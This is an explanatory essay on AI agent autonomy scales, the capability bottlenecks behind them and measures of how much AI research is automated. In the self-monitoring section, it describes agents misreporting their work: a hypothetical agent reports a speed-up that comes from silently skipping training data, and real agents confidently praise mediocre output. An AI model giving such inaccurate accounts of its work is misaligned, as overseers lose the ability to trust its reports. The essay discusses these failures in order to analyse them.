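# Capability bottlenecks behind the levels of AI agent autonomy and AI-assisted research

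## What autonomy, capability and bottleneck mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a bug can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try something else. Companies use agents mostly to write software, but also for customer service, web research and office work. AI laboratories also use them to help build the next models.

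Agents differ widely in how much they do without a person. Some carry out one command at a time, while others pursue a goal for days with someone checking on them each morning. Several research groups have published scales that rank agents by this difference. A common explanation for why agents don't rank higher is that they still lose what they learn, plan long work poorly, cope badly with unfamiliar tasks or overlook their own mistakes. Whether these weaknesses hold agents back, and whether the same ones hold back AI research, depends partly on what we mean by autonomy, capability and bottleneck.

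### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes who directs the process. Its *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for a system in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in each one, and "agent" for a system in which the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

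In one round of the loop, the model receives a block of text that contains the instruction, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. It produces more text, including a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the output to the record, and the model receives the longer record in the next round. The rounds continue until the model's output marks the task as finished or a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, ends the work.

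Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold, or harness. It runs the loop and the tools, reads and writes notes, restarts things that crash and may hand parts of the job to sub-agents, which are copies of a model with narrower tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a claim about what an agent can do applies to the model and scaffold together.

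Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use does not change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that every call to the model starts from scratch. The only information available is what fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account in one call. The guide gives the example of a window that holds 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, while a book of half a million words takes up roughly 670,000. Newer models have longer windows, but an agent that works for days will exceed any fixed window with its tool outputs alone.

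An agent therefore loses what it learns in a session unless that information is saved. Scaffolds save it by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or by letting the model write notes to files. Both methods require choosing what to keep before knowing what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy in which the scaffold stores the full log outside the context window and the model can reread passages from it. A long context window does not solve the same problem, because the model may still start each new session with nothing from earlier ones.

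### Ability, permission and autonomy

An AI agent's capability, permission and autonomy are easy to confuse. Capability is the range of tasks an agent completes when it has the chance. Permission covers the tools, accounts and actions its operators allow it, and the steps that need someone's approval. Autonomy is how much the agent does and decides without a person stepping in.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from an agent's capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, yet it may run all day in the background without supervision. Another agent may have a browser, a terminal and a mailbox and still consult its user before every step. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) instead defines autonomy as the share of decisions an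 agent takes without a person. The same system can be more autonomous under one definition than the other, since an agent designed to work alone may in practice stop every few minutes to ask a question.

The most common measure of capability on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. Time horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended.

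An agent can also be capable of more autonomy than it is given. Anthropic studied records of the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks its user to approve each action. It concluded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison behind this conclusion is loose, because it sets the running time of real sessions beside METR's measure of difficulty. The possibility still matters for any argument about bottlenecks, because an agent's close supervision may be due to a cautious manager or an unchanged default setting rather than a missing ability.

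### Four capabilities in one week of work

Suppose a company trains a new version of its AI model every month, at great expense. It gives an agent one week and an allowance of computing time to make the training job cheaper without making the resulting model worse. Nobody will check the work until the week is over. The agent has to find out where the money goes, think of changes, test them on small runs, combine those that help, confirm the result on a larger run and hand over working code.

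Some parts of this job are already used as tests. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so comparing the models with each other and with the person is more informative than the multiple itself.

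The project that Nijkamp and colleagues ran at Salesforce lasted ten days, which is closer to the imagined week. Their agent reproduced a published result about reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and reward, while a person checked in once a day. The project is a single case, which they call an existence proof, but it shows which parts of such work are hard.

**Persistent memory** is information an agent keeps and can use after its context window or session has ended. On Monday the agent in the example discovers that a faster way of storing numbers makes training collapse after several thousand steps. By Thursday its context has filled up and been reset many times. Without a saved note, the agent may spend another day on the same method or put the faulty change into the final code. The Salesforce agent went through 47 context resets in ten days and resumed its work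 from files each time.

Continual learning is a broader ability. It means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, through changed weights or stored knowledge. An agent that remembers Monday's failure has memory, and it would also have learned if it were better at finding waste by its third such job. At Salesforce, a sub-agent stopped watching a job that was still running, which left expensive machines idle. The system added a rule to every later set of instructions. When the mistake happened again, it added a block in the scaffold, and the mistake did not recur. Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning, because no weights changed.

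**Planning** is choosing, ordering and revising steps towards a goal over a long piece of work. An agent with flawless notes could still spend four days optimizing a part of the code that accounts for 2% of the bill, leaving no time for the confirming run. It could also change five things at once and be unable to tell which helped. In the Salesforce project, three undirected sessions left a training step at 958 seconds and produced no diagnosis. A supervising session then wrote down six ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and sent the sub-agent new directions every half hour. The step time fell to 180 seconds.

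**Generalisation** is doing well on tasks unlike those a model was trained or tested on. If the company uses unusual chips and in-house software that appears in no public code, an agent that knows only the standard tricks will see no gain from them and have nothing else to try, even if its notes and plans are careful. Skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another. For example, a note from METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight than on software and research tasks.

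**Self-monitoring** is noticing one's own errors, judging one's own confidence, and knowing when to stop or ask. Suppose the agent finds a change that halves the running time, but only because the new code silently skips half of the training data. A short test hardly shows the damage, so the agent reports a success and the company trains a worse model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses the psychological term metacognition for the underlying ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. An engineer at Anthropic who built a scaffold for long coding jobs found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the agent critical of itself. Salesforce also used a separate reviewer, with no memory of the preceding conversation,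 and its 30 reviews found seven critical problems.

The Salesforce agent therefore relied on more than its model for the four capabilities. Files supplied much of the memory, the reviewer did much of the error-checking, and the agent referred 25 questions to the person in charge.

### When a weakness is a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a missing capability or resource that keeps a level of autonomy out of reach even when everything else improves. To test whether a weakness is a bottleneck for a week of unsupervised work, we can ask whether the agent could do that work if it got better at everything else.

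An agent that cannot tell a real saving from skipped data fails this test. Faster coding and better notes would only get it to its false result sooner. A second agent often makes coding mistakes, but a test catches each one within a minute and the agent corrects it. These mistakes add a few hours and some expense. The agent still produces a cheaper training job by the end of the week, so this weakness slows its work without preventing it from reaching the level.

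Whether a weakness is a bottleneck depends on the agent's level of autonomy. If an engineer reads every change before it takes effect, poor self-monitoring in the agent may do no harm, because the engineer does the monitoring. Whether a weakness is a bottleneck also depends on the scaffold, and here the literature disagrees. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares an artificial mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and names long-term memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck, with models of the time scoring near 0%. It treats long context windows as a workaround that hides this gap and cannot replace real memory. Yet the Salesforce agent worked for ten days with only a set of well-kept files as memory. A near-zero score on one ability shows a weakness, but testing whether it is a bottleneck requires an attempt at the actual work with the best available substitutes.

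The engineer at Anthropic ran a practical version of the test in reverse, removing supports one at a time because cutting many at once made it hard to see which ones mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into short sprints, but it still attempted too little without a separate planner. The evaluator was worth the expense only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. Forced context resets had been essential for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as its context window filled, but Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this. Findings about bottlenecks can therefore become outdated quickly and should name the model tested.

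Some bottlenecks lie outside the model. Nijkamp and colleagues list cost and machine failure among the seven bottlenecks they derive for long-running agents.

### Why AI research may have different limits

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. Anthropic divides it into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The imagined week is mostly engineering, since the company has already chosen the goal. It would become research if the agent had to ask whether the company should be training a different kind of model. Answering that takes research judgement, which means deciding which problems and experiments matter, which results to trust and when to give up.

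An agent in this setting will probably meet different limits from an agent that handles refunds or books travel. Much of AI engineering produces results that a machine can check, such as running time or a score on a test set, so the agent has less self-monitoring to do. These checks help only as far as the measure captures the goal, as the skipped data shows. The users are also experts, who can specify a task, recognise a suspicious result and repair the scaffold, which ordinary users often cannot do. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

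A failed experiment also does less harm than a refund sent to the wrong person, because it can be discarded. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Where checking is easy, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time, but in practice attempts are not independent. On tasks close to the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repetition helps.

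Computing power, by contrast, limits AI R&D more than it limits customer service. The Salesforce project used 2,215 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to reproduce one published result, and experiments at the scale of a leading laboratory need far more. An agent that answers customers needs little beyond the computing power to run its own model. In AI R&D, even an agent with none of the four weaknesses would have to wait for its training runs to finish.

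## General scales of agent autonomy and the capabilities they require

Many scales of agent autonomy are modeled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. Its six levels run from full control by the driver to a car that drives itself under all conditions. The levels in between specify what the driver still has to do, such as staying ready to take over. Scales for AI agents have to cover far more kinds of work. They also differ in whether a higher level means a more capable agent or only a less supervised one, which matters for any claim about bottlenecks.

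### Levels that capability unlocks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) sets out an influential early scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs well on most of the mental tasks people do. It first ranks systems by capability. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must meet a level's standard on most non-physical tasks, and a narrow system only on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI in September 2023.

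A second scale ranks autonomy, and the authors name the capability likely to "unlock" each level.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
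| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The scale also lists a weaker system as a possibility for some levels, but not for Level 5. For example, Emerging AGI might support a collaborator, and Exceptional narrow AI might support an expert.

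Morris and colleagues expect designers and users to choose a level of autonomy that suits the task and its risks, which may be well below the highest available. For example, a learner driver will still need a car without automation after self-driving cars become common.

They add that the top three levels may work well only if the system also has certain metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help and modelling what that person thinks. This requirement has held up better than the percentile ratings. The Salesforce agent, with one human check-in a day, was near Level 4 or 5 for that project. Yet current models remain far weaker at some kinds of work than at software, so a high level of autonomy in one field evidently doesn't require Exceptional performance in most others. This casts some doubt on the scale but doesn't refute it, because a single research project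 is much narrower than the general personal assistant the authors had in mind for Level 5.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice and name their five levels after the user's role. To show how much freedom the developer has, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same at every level and give it the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

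A user acting as **operator** plans the report and chooses the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. With the user as **collaborator**, the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. With the user as **consultant**, the agent plans and does the work but asks for direction, for instance on which literature to read more closely. The user can comment or pause the agent but may have no way to take control. With the user as **approver**, the agent chooses the datasets and the format, and stops only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs the user's approval for a consequential action. A user acting as **observer** receives the finished report and has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

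The example shows that a capable agent can run at any of the five levels. It can't show the same for a weak agent, because the agent in the example is already good enough to write the report alone.

A developer can give an agent any level of autonomy, but the agent's capability limits the level at which it is useful. If a developer removed every request for approval from a weak agent, the user would by definition become an observer, but would receive a bad report.

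Feng and colleagues return to this ceiling when they discuss measurement. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a standby user gives approvals, then feedback, then more active help, until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needs to reach the threshold.

If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with feedback, a success threshold of 90% makes the user a consultant, 70% an approver and 50% an observer. Lowering the threshold raises the level of autonomy without any change to the model. Easier tasks would have the same effect, so the ceiling on autonomy depends on the agent, the tasks and the standard of success. The procedure assumes that help improves the result, but Feng and colleagues concede that it sometimes won't, since a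 user who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, write the ceiling into the scale itself. They work at ExxonMobil, which needed a way to approve agents for use, and they rate capability (C1 to C5) separately from allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). Each capability level has a highest permitted autonomy level:

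- C1 systems recognise patterns and return results when someone calls on them, so they may do only small, bounded tasks (A1).
- C2 systems reason well enough to give advice (A2).
- C3 systems plan and use tools on tasks that people define, and may act under supervision (A3).
- C4 systems turn a goal into a multi-step piece of work and may carry it out without approval of each step (A4).
- C5 systems also monitor themselves and adapt over long periods, and may run operations within policies that people set (A5).

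Both systems described run one level below the autonomy their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue the whole goal by itself (C4), but a person supervises it because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could act under supervision (C3) but only gives advice, because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well can't be undone.

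These gaps come from caution, which supports Feng and colleagues. But limited capability also shaped the first system, whose designers kept each sub-agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because models become less reliable over longer ones. The ratings are the company's own judgements, and the study of how much they vary between reviewers is still to come. Even so, both systems have the kind of gap between ability and use that Anthropic called a deployment overhang.

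### Four properties instead of one

A single scale also hides large differences between agents at the same level. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. Their autonomy levels adapt the scale for driving automation. Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings, and the same power rates higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity runs from one direct goal, through goals that need many sub-goals in the right order, to goals the agent generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

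They rate four systems, all older than today's agents. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, while Claude scores 3, 4 and 3. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality. Although these scores are also judgements, it is hard to dispute that a narrow system can need less supervision than a much more general one. A system's abilities therefore can't be inferred from its level of autonomy alone.

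Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link better reasoning to both autonomy and goal complexity, but they link memory to goal complexity, because it lets an agent carry out a sequence of actions that depends on earlier events. On this view, an agent without lasting memory can still run unsupervised, but it struggles with goals that take a long time to reach.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), an agent's level rises as its user provides less input and its developers write less of the code that directs it. The Salesforce agent ranks high on the first measure because it needed little from its user, but lower on the second because it depended on an elaborate scaffold. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels of autonomy for scientific work and recommends reporting capability, generality and reliability separately from the level.

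### Seven bottlenecks in a week of work

Nijkamp and colleagues start from the length of the job, which none of these scales does, and derive their seven bottlenecks from it. They call this length *H*, measure it in actions, tokens or hours, and compare it with four other quantities: the context window (*C*), the lifetime of one software process (*P*), the interval at which a person attends (*A*) and the interval between failures of the components the agent depends on (*F*). When the work outlasts one of these, a person supervising the agent closely keeps the work going by restarting a program or repeating an instruction, whereas an autonomous system has to do this itself.

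Four bottlenecks arise because *H* is much larger than *C*, *P*, *A* and *F*. A fifth arises because the work is too much for one process. The last two, correctness and cost, grow with both length and autonomy.

As an illustration, suppose the agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour, or 8.4 million over a 168-hour week. Suppose also that its process lasts a day, that a person checks on it once a day, and that the work depends on 20 components, each of which fails about once in 30 days. For delegation and correctness, the table scales the Salesforce project down to a week and gives a range because the agent's clock ran on only eight of the ten days.

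| Bottleneck | What happens during the week | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon (*C* is too short) | The work fills a 128,000-token window about 66 times, or a million-token window about 8 times | Short summaries of the work at several time scales |
| State (*P* is too short) | Seven processes run in turn, with six handovers | Files from which a new process can resume |
| Autonomy (*A* is too short) | Nobody prompts the agent for about 24 hours at a stretch | Its own clock, a written goal and a record of past decisions |
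| Resilience (*F* is too short) | About 4.7 components fail | Ways to detect failures and restart without a person |
| Delegation | Between 307 and 383 sessions by sub-agents | Written instructions, and a route for questions to travel back up |
| Correctness | Between 148 and 185 rounds of decisions, with no person checking each one | Tests fixed in advance and a separate reviewer |
| Cost | Spending grows with every hour, but the budget stays the same | Cheaper models for routine work |

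Under these assumptions, the chance that no component fails during the week is just under 1%, so the agent has to expect failures. It also has to stay within its budget. If the budget is *B* and the best model costs *c* per hour, the agent can afford *B*/*c* hours. At $100 an hour, a budget of $10,000 pays for 100 of the 168 hours in a week. The agent can finish the week if it uses a second model, at $20 an hour, for about half of the hours.

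The Salesforce record contains a real counterpart to the first row, with 47 context resets, or between 33 and 41 a week. That rate overstates how often the context limit forced a reset, because the system also started fresh sessions to save money.

The derivation is convincing where it applies, because it depends on arithmetic and not on the faults of any particular model, but it applies only while the work is longer than each limit. A window of ten million tokens would hold this entire imagined week and remove the horizon bottleneck, though a month of work would bring it back. The derivation also identifies jobs that something has to do without showing that the model has to do them, since a simple script can, for example, restart a failed process.

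The list omits generalisation. Its seven bottlenecks follow from the length of the work, so they are the same for a week of routine work and a week of wholly unfamiliar work, although the unfamiliar work is harder for an agent. The list covers planning only in part, through the instructions passed between sub-agents. It therefore covers much more of what an agent needs to keep working for a week than of what it needs to make good decisions during that time.

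### Frameworks that score separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* tests abilities separately instead of defining levels. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%, so that a total score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

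This zero comes from a strict test. A tester gives the model something to learn, such as a 3,000-word story or a procedure for cleaning up a dataset. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the tester opens a new session with external tools switched off and asks for the material again. A bare model is almost bound to fail, because the test rules out the notes and files that working agents rely on.

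The weights don't match the demands of long unsupervised work either. Planning counts for 1% of the total, and its tests are puzzles, such as fitting three European cities and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip. Self-monitoring has no category. The closest item, avoiding made-up facts, counts for 4%, and both models also scored zero on it. An agent could therefore get a high total while planning long projects poorly and overlooking its own mistakes.

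Several critics have criticized the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence. The score's creators themselves warn that a system could reach 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of abilities.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, so that one very low score pulls down the result. For working memory, GPT-5 scored 100% with text, 0% with sound, 25% with images and 50% on tasks that combine them. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, while the geometric mean is 1.9%.

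The direction of that change means more than its size, which depends on the number used in place of zero. A true zero would make the whole product zero, so the published figure implies that a tiny positive number was substituted. Using 0.0001% reproduces the 1.9%, whereas 0.1% would give 10.6%. A more serious problem is that a geometric mean treats every ability as indispensable, yet an agent that can't remember sounds may still write software well. The geometric mean keeps strengths from hiding a weakness, as they can in an ordinary average, but it can underrate an agent whose weakness is irrelevant to its work.

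People who accept the scores can also disagree about what they imply. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. Khoja helped create the score, which suggests that someone can accept the zero for memory storage without considering it a lasting barrier.

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of current systems into five groups: keeping a persistent state, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. Its most useful distinction, within the first group, is between keeping information and revising it. The paper cites Belief-R, a test in which many models struggled to update their conclusions reliably when given new information, and those that adapted more readily tended to be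 less stable.

This matters for an agent that depends on notes. Suppose it records on Monday that a method fails, then on Wednesday fixes the bug that caused the failure. Even if its notes are stored well, an agent that merely retrieves Monday's note will keep avoiding a method that now works.

The taxonomy comes from a narrative review of the literature, with no formal count or new experiment, and it doesn't establish which gap stops agents from doing more. The categories also depend on who chooses them. Lassiter and Bent also organise their survey around five dimensions, which overlap heavily with the taxonomy's but don't include self-monitoring.

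### What each level requires

The table organizes these requirements by the user roles from Feng and colleagues. Their descriptions cover behaviour, so the entries on memory and unfamiliar problems are partly inferences from what the user no longer does. The table assumes work that lasts longer than one session.

| User's role | Planning | Persistent memory | Self-monitoring | Unfamiliar problems |
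|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Short steps; the user plans the rest | Little, because the user keeps track of the work | Notice when a choice depends on the user's preferences | The user deals with them |
| Collaborator | Draft a plan and share out the work | Keep up with a plan that both sides change | Report obstacles and hand work over | The user takes the parts the agent does badly |
| Consultant | Plan and carry out the task, with advice | Keep earlier feedback and apply it | Judge when to ask for advice | The user supplies expert knowledge |
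| Approver | Plan and revise without advice | Remember which actions need approval | Judge which actions are consequential | The agent solves most and asks when stuck |
| Observer | Plan and revise until the work is done | Keep everything the work depends on | Find and repair errors alone | The agent solves all of them |

The demands on planning and memory grow steadily down the table, but the kind of self-monitoring required changes. An agent whose user acts as a consultant or approver has to know when to ask, while one whose user only observes has nobody to ask and must correct itself. The frameworks contradict each other at Level 5, where Morris and colleagues expect the agent to know when to consult people but Feng and colleagues give the user no way to answer.

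### Whether the order of the levels is real

Even in principle, an agent fit for Level 4 may not be able to do everything Level 3 requires, although the numbering implies that each level includes the abilities of the one below. Collaboration involves more communication than any other role, with frequent handovers and a plan that keeps changing, so an agent could complete a task well on its own and still be a poor collaborator. Similarly, near the bottom of the ExxonMobil scale, agents at A1 carry out small tasks and agents at A2 only give advice, and a system might easily be good at either one without the other.

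Uneven abilities make the problem worse. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. An agent with strong planning and weak self-monitoring might need only an observer on a job where automatic tests catch its errors, but an operator on a job where nothing does. Its level would differ between the two jobs, and an average would not accurately describe its autonomy in either.

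Evaluators could test the order by trying many agents in all five roles on the same tasks and recording where each one succeeds. Five roles allow 32 combinations of success and failure, but only six fit a strict order, in which an agent passes every level up to some point and fails every level above it. If nearly all agents fell into those six, the levels would reflect a real progression, whereas a wide scatter would mean that they are labels for different working arrangements. So far the frameworks rest on definitions and examples rather than tests of this kind. Scales limited to one kind of work, such as those for AI research (Epoch AI's runs from AL0 to AL5), avoid some of the unevenness, but the tasks within that work still differ.

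## Scales for how much of AI research is automated

AI research ranges from fixing broken code to deciding which kind of model to build next. People can measure how much of it is automated by rating each task, asking whether AI could take over a whole job, or asking how much progress would continue without human researchers. The same system can rate highly on the first measure and poorly on the last.

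Many of these scales depend on the division between engineering and research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, matches this division to two jobs, research engineer and research scientist, which overlap in practice. At the time, engineering, especially coding, was among the areas where AI helped most.

### Rating one task at a time

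The most detailed scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch modelled the scale on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research because its first task for computer research scientists, for example, is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

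Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The group split a task whenever AI could plausibly take over one part much earlier than another. It split tasks that need research judgement, or "taste", into especially small parts because people disagree about them.

Each task gets an automation level from 0 (AL0) to 5 (AL5). The last column shows what each level would look like for a researcher who wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data improves a model.

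| Level | What AI does | The near-duplicates task |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | Nothing | The researcher writes the filter, trains one model with it and one without, and compares them |
| AL1: Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, ideas or polishing, without changing how the work is done | AI finds a forgotten command and tidies the final write-up |
| AL2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts parts of the filter, and the researcher checks every line and writes the rest |
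| AL3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes the whole filter and the training scripts, but the researcher designs the comparison and interprets the result |
| AL4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI designs and runs the comparison. The researcher notices that one model saw more text than the other, asks for a fairer run and approves the new result |
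| AL5: Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | AI notices the unfair comparison, repeats the run and delivers a result that nobody needs to check |

Going from AL3 to AL4 mainly requires planning, because the agent has to turn a question into a sequence of experiments. Going from AL4 to AL5 requires self-monitoring. An AL4 agent can miss an unfair comparison and still be useful, because a person checks for that kind of mistake.

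Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically, so an average rating could be misleading. If 54 of 60 tasks were rated AL5 and the other six AL2, the average would be 4.7. But research would still depend on people if those six included choosing experiments and judging results. Some tasks may also disappear before AI masters them. For example, agents that share information in other ways may never need to write memos for colleagues.

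Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI R&D its own models perform. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the measure uses Epoch AI's levels, and by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

### From set tasks to choosing the problem

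Anthropic has also described a progression based on how its employees' work changes with experience. A new engineer carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people choose the problem, for example by deciding what the team should build next quarter.

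In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic places Claude at different points on this progression for engineering and research. In engineering, Claude can take a vaguely specified problem and work out a method. In research, it matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. In both, it remains much weaker at choosing goals.

This progression complements Epoch AI's levels, which rate each task separately. Choosing a problem is one of those tasks, so an agent could be at AL5 for running experiments and AL1 for deciding which ones to run.

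If choosing the problem matters most in research, success at the first two stages may be weak evidence of how close AI is to improving itself. Anthropic takes this objection seriously but thinks it overstates the role of big ideas. Inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, each person can steer many more projects if they only have to set directions.

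The argument is reasonable for the speed of research, but it doesn't remove the need for people. Poor judgement may therefore be a bottleneck for unsupervised research but not for faster research. Anthropic also admits it is unclear whether current training methods can produce the missing judgement, and a new kind of model may be necessary.

OpenAI's goals cover a similar range in two steps. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

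OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher", a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

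Neither definition specifies a success rate or how often a person may step in. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one intervention. A system can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of an intern and still need frequent correction.

The two goals differ mainly in who directs the work. When OpenAI announced the intern, people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An automated researcher would presumably have to take over some of the priority-setting and judging, although OpenAI's definition keeps a human supervisor. That makes it a less ambitious goal than recursive self-improvement without people, which OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

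### What happens when the people leave

Task ratings can't show whether a research organisation would keep going without its staff. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, addresses this by imagining that everyone leaves and asking what happens to output. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defines three milestones for any sector:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which machines alone make some progress, however slow. In farming, removing people would still cut output by 100%, because tractors and harvesters don't run a farm by themselves.
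- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

Suppose an AI company's researchers and agents together produce 100 units of progress a month. The figures below are invented, and each row resets the total to 100 so the losses are easy to compare.

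| Output without people | Output without AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None |
| 3 | 40 | Adequacy |
| 35 | 30 | Parity |
| 80 | 10 | Cotra's earlier definition of full automation |
| 105 | 5 | Supremacy |

In the second row, the company loses 97 units without people and 60 without AI. The losses add up to more than 100 because people and agents make each other more productive. An agent can therefore be very valuable long before it can work alone. Parity is also a lower standard than it may seem, because the company in the third row would still lose 65% of its output without people, and Cotra expects people to remain better at many important parts of the work at parity.

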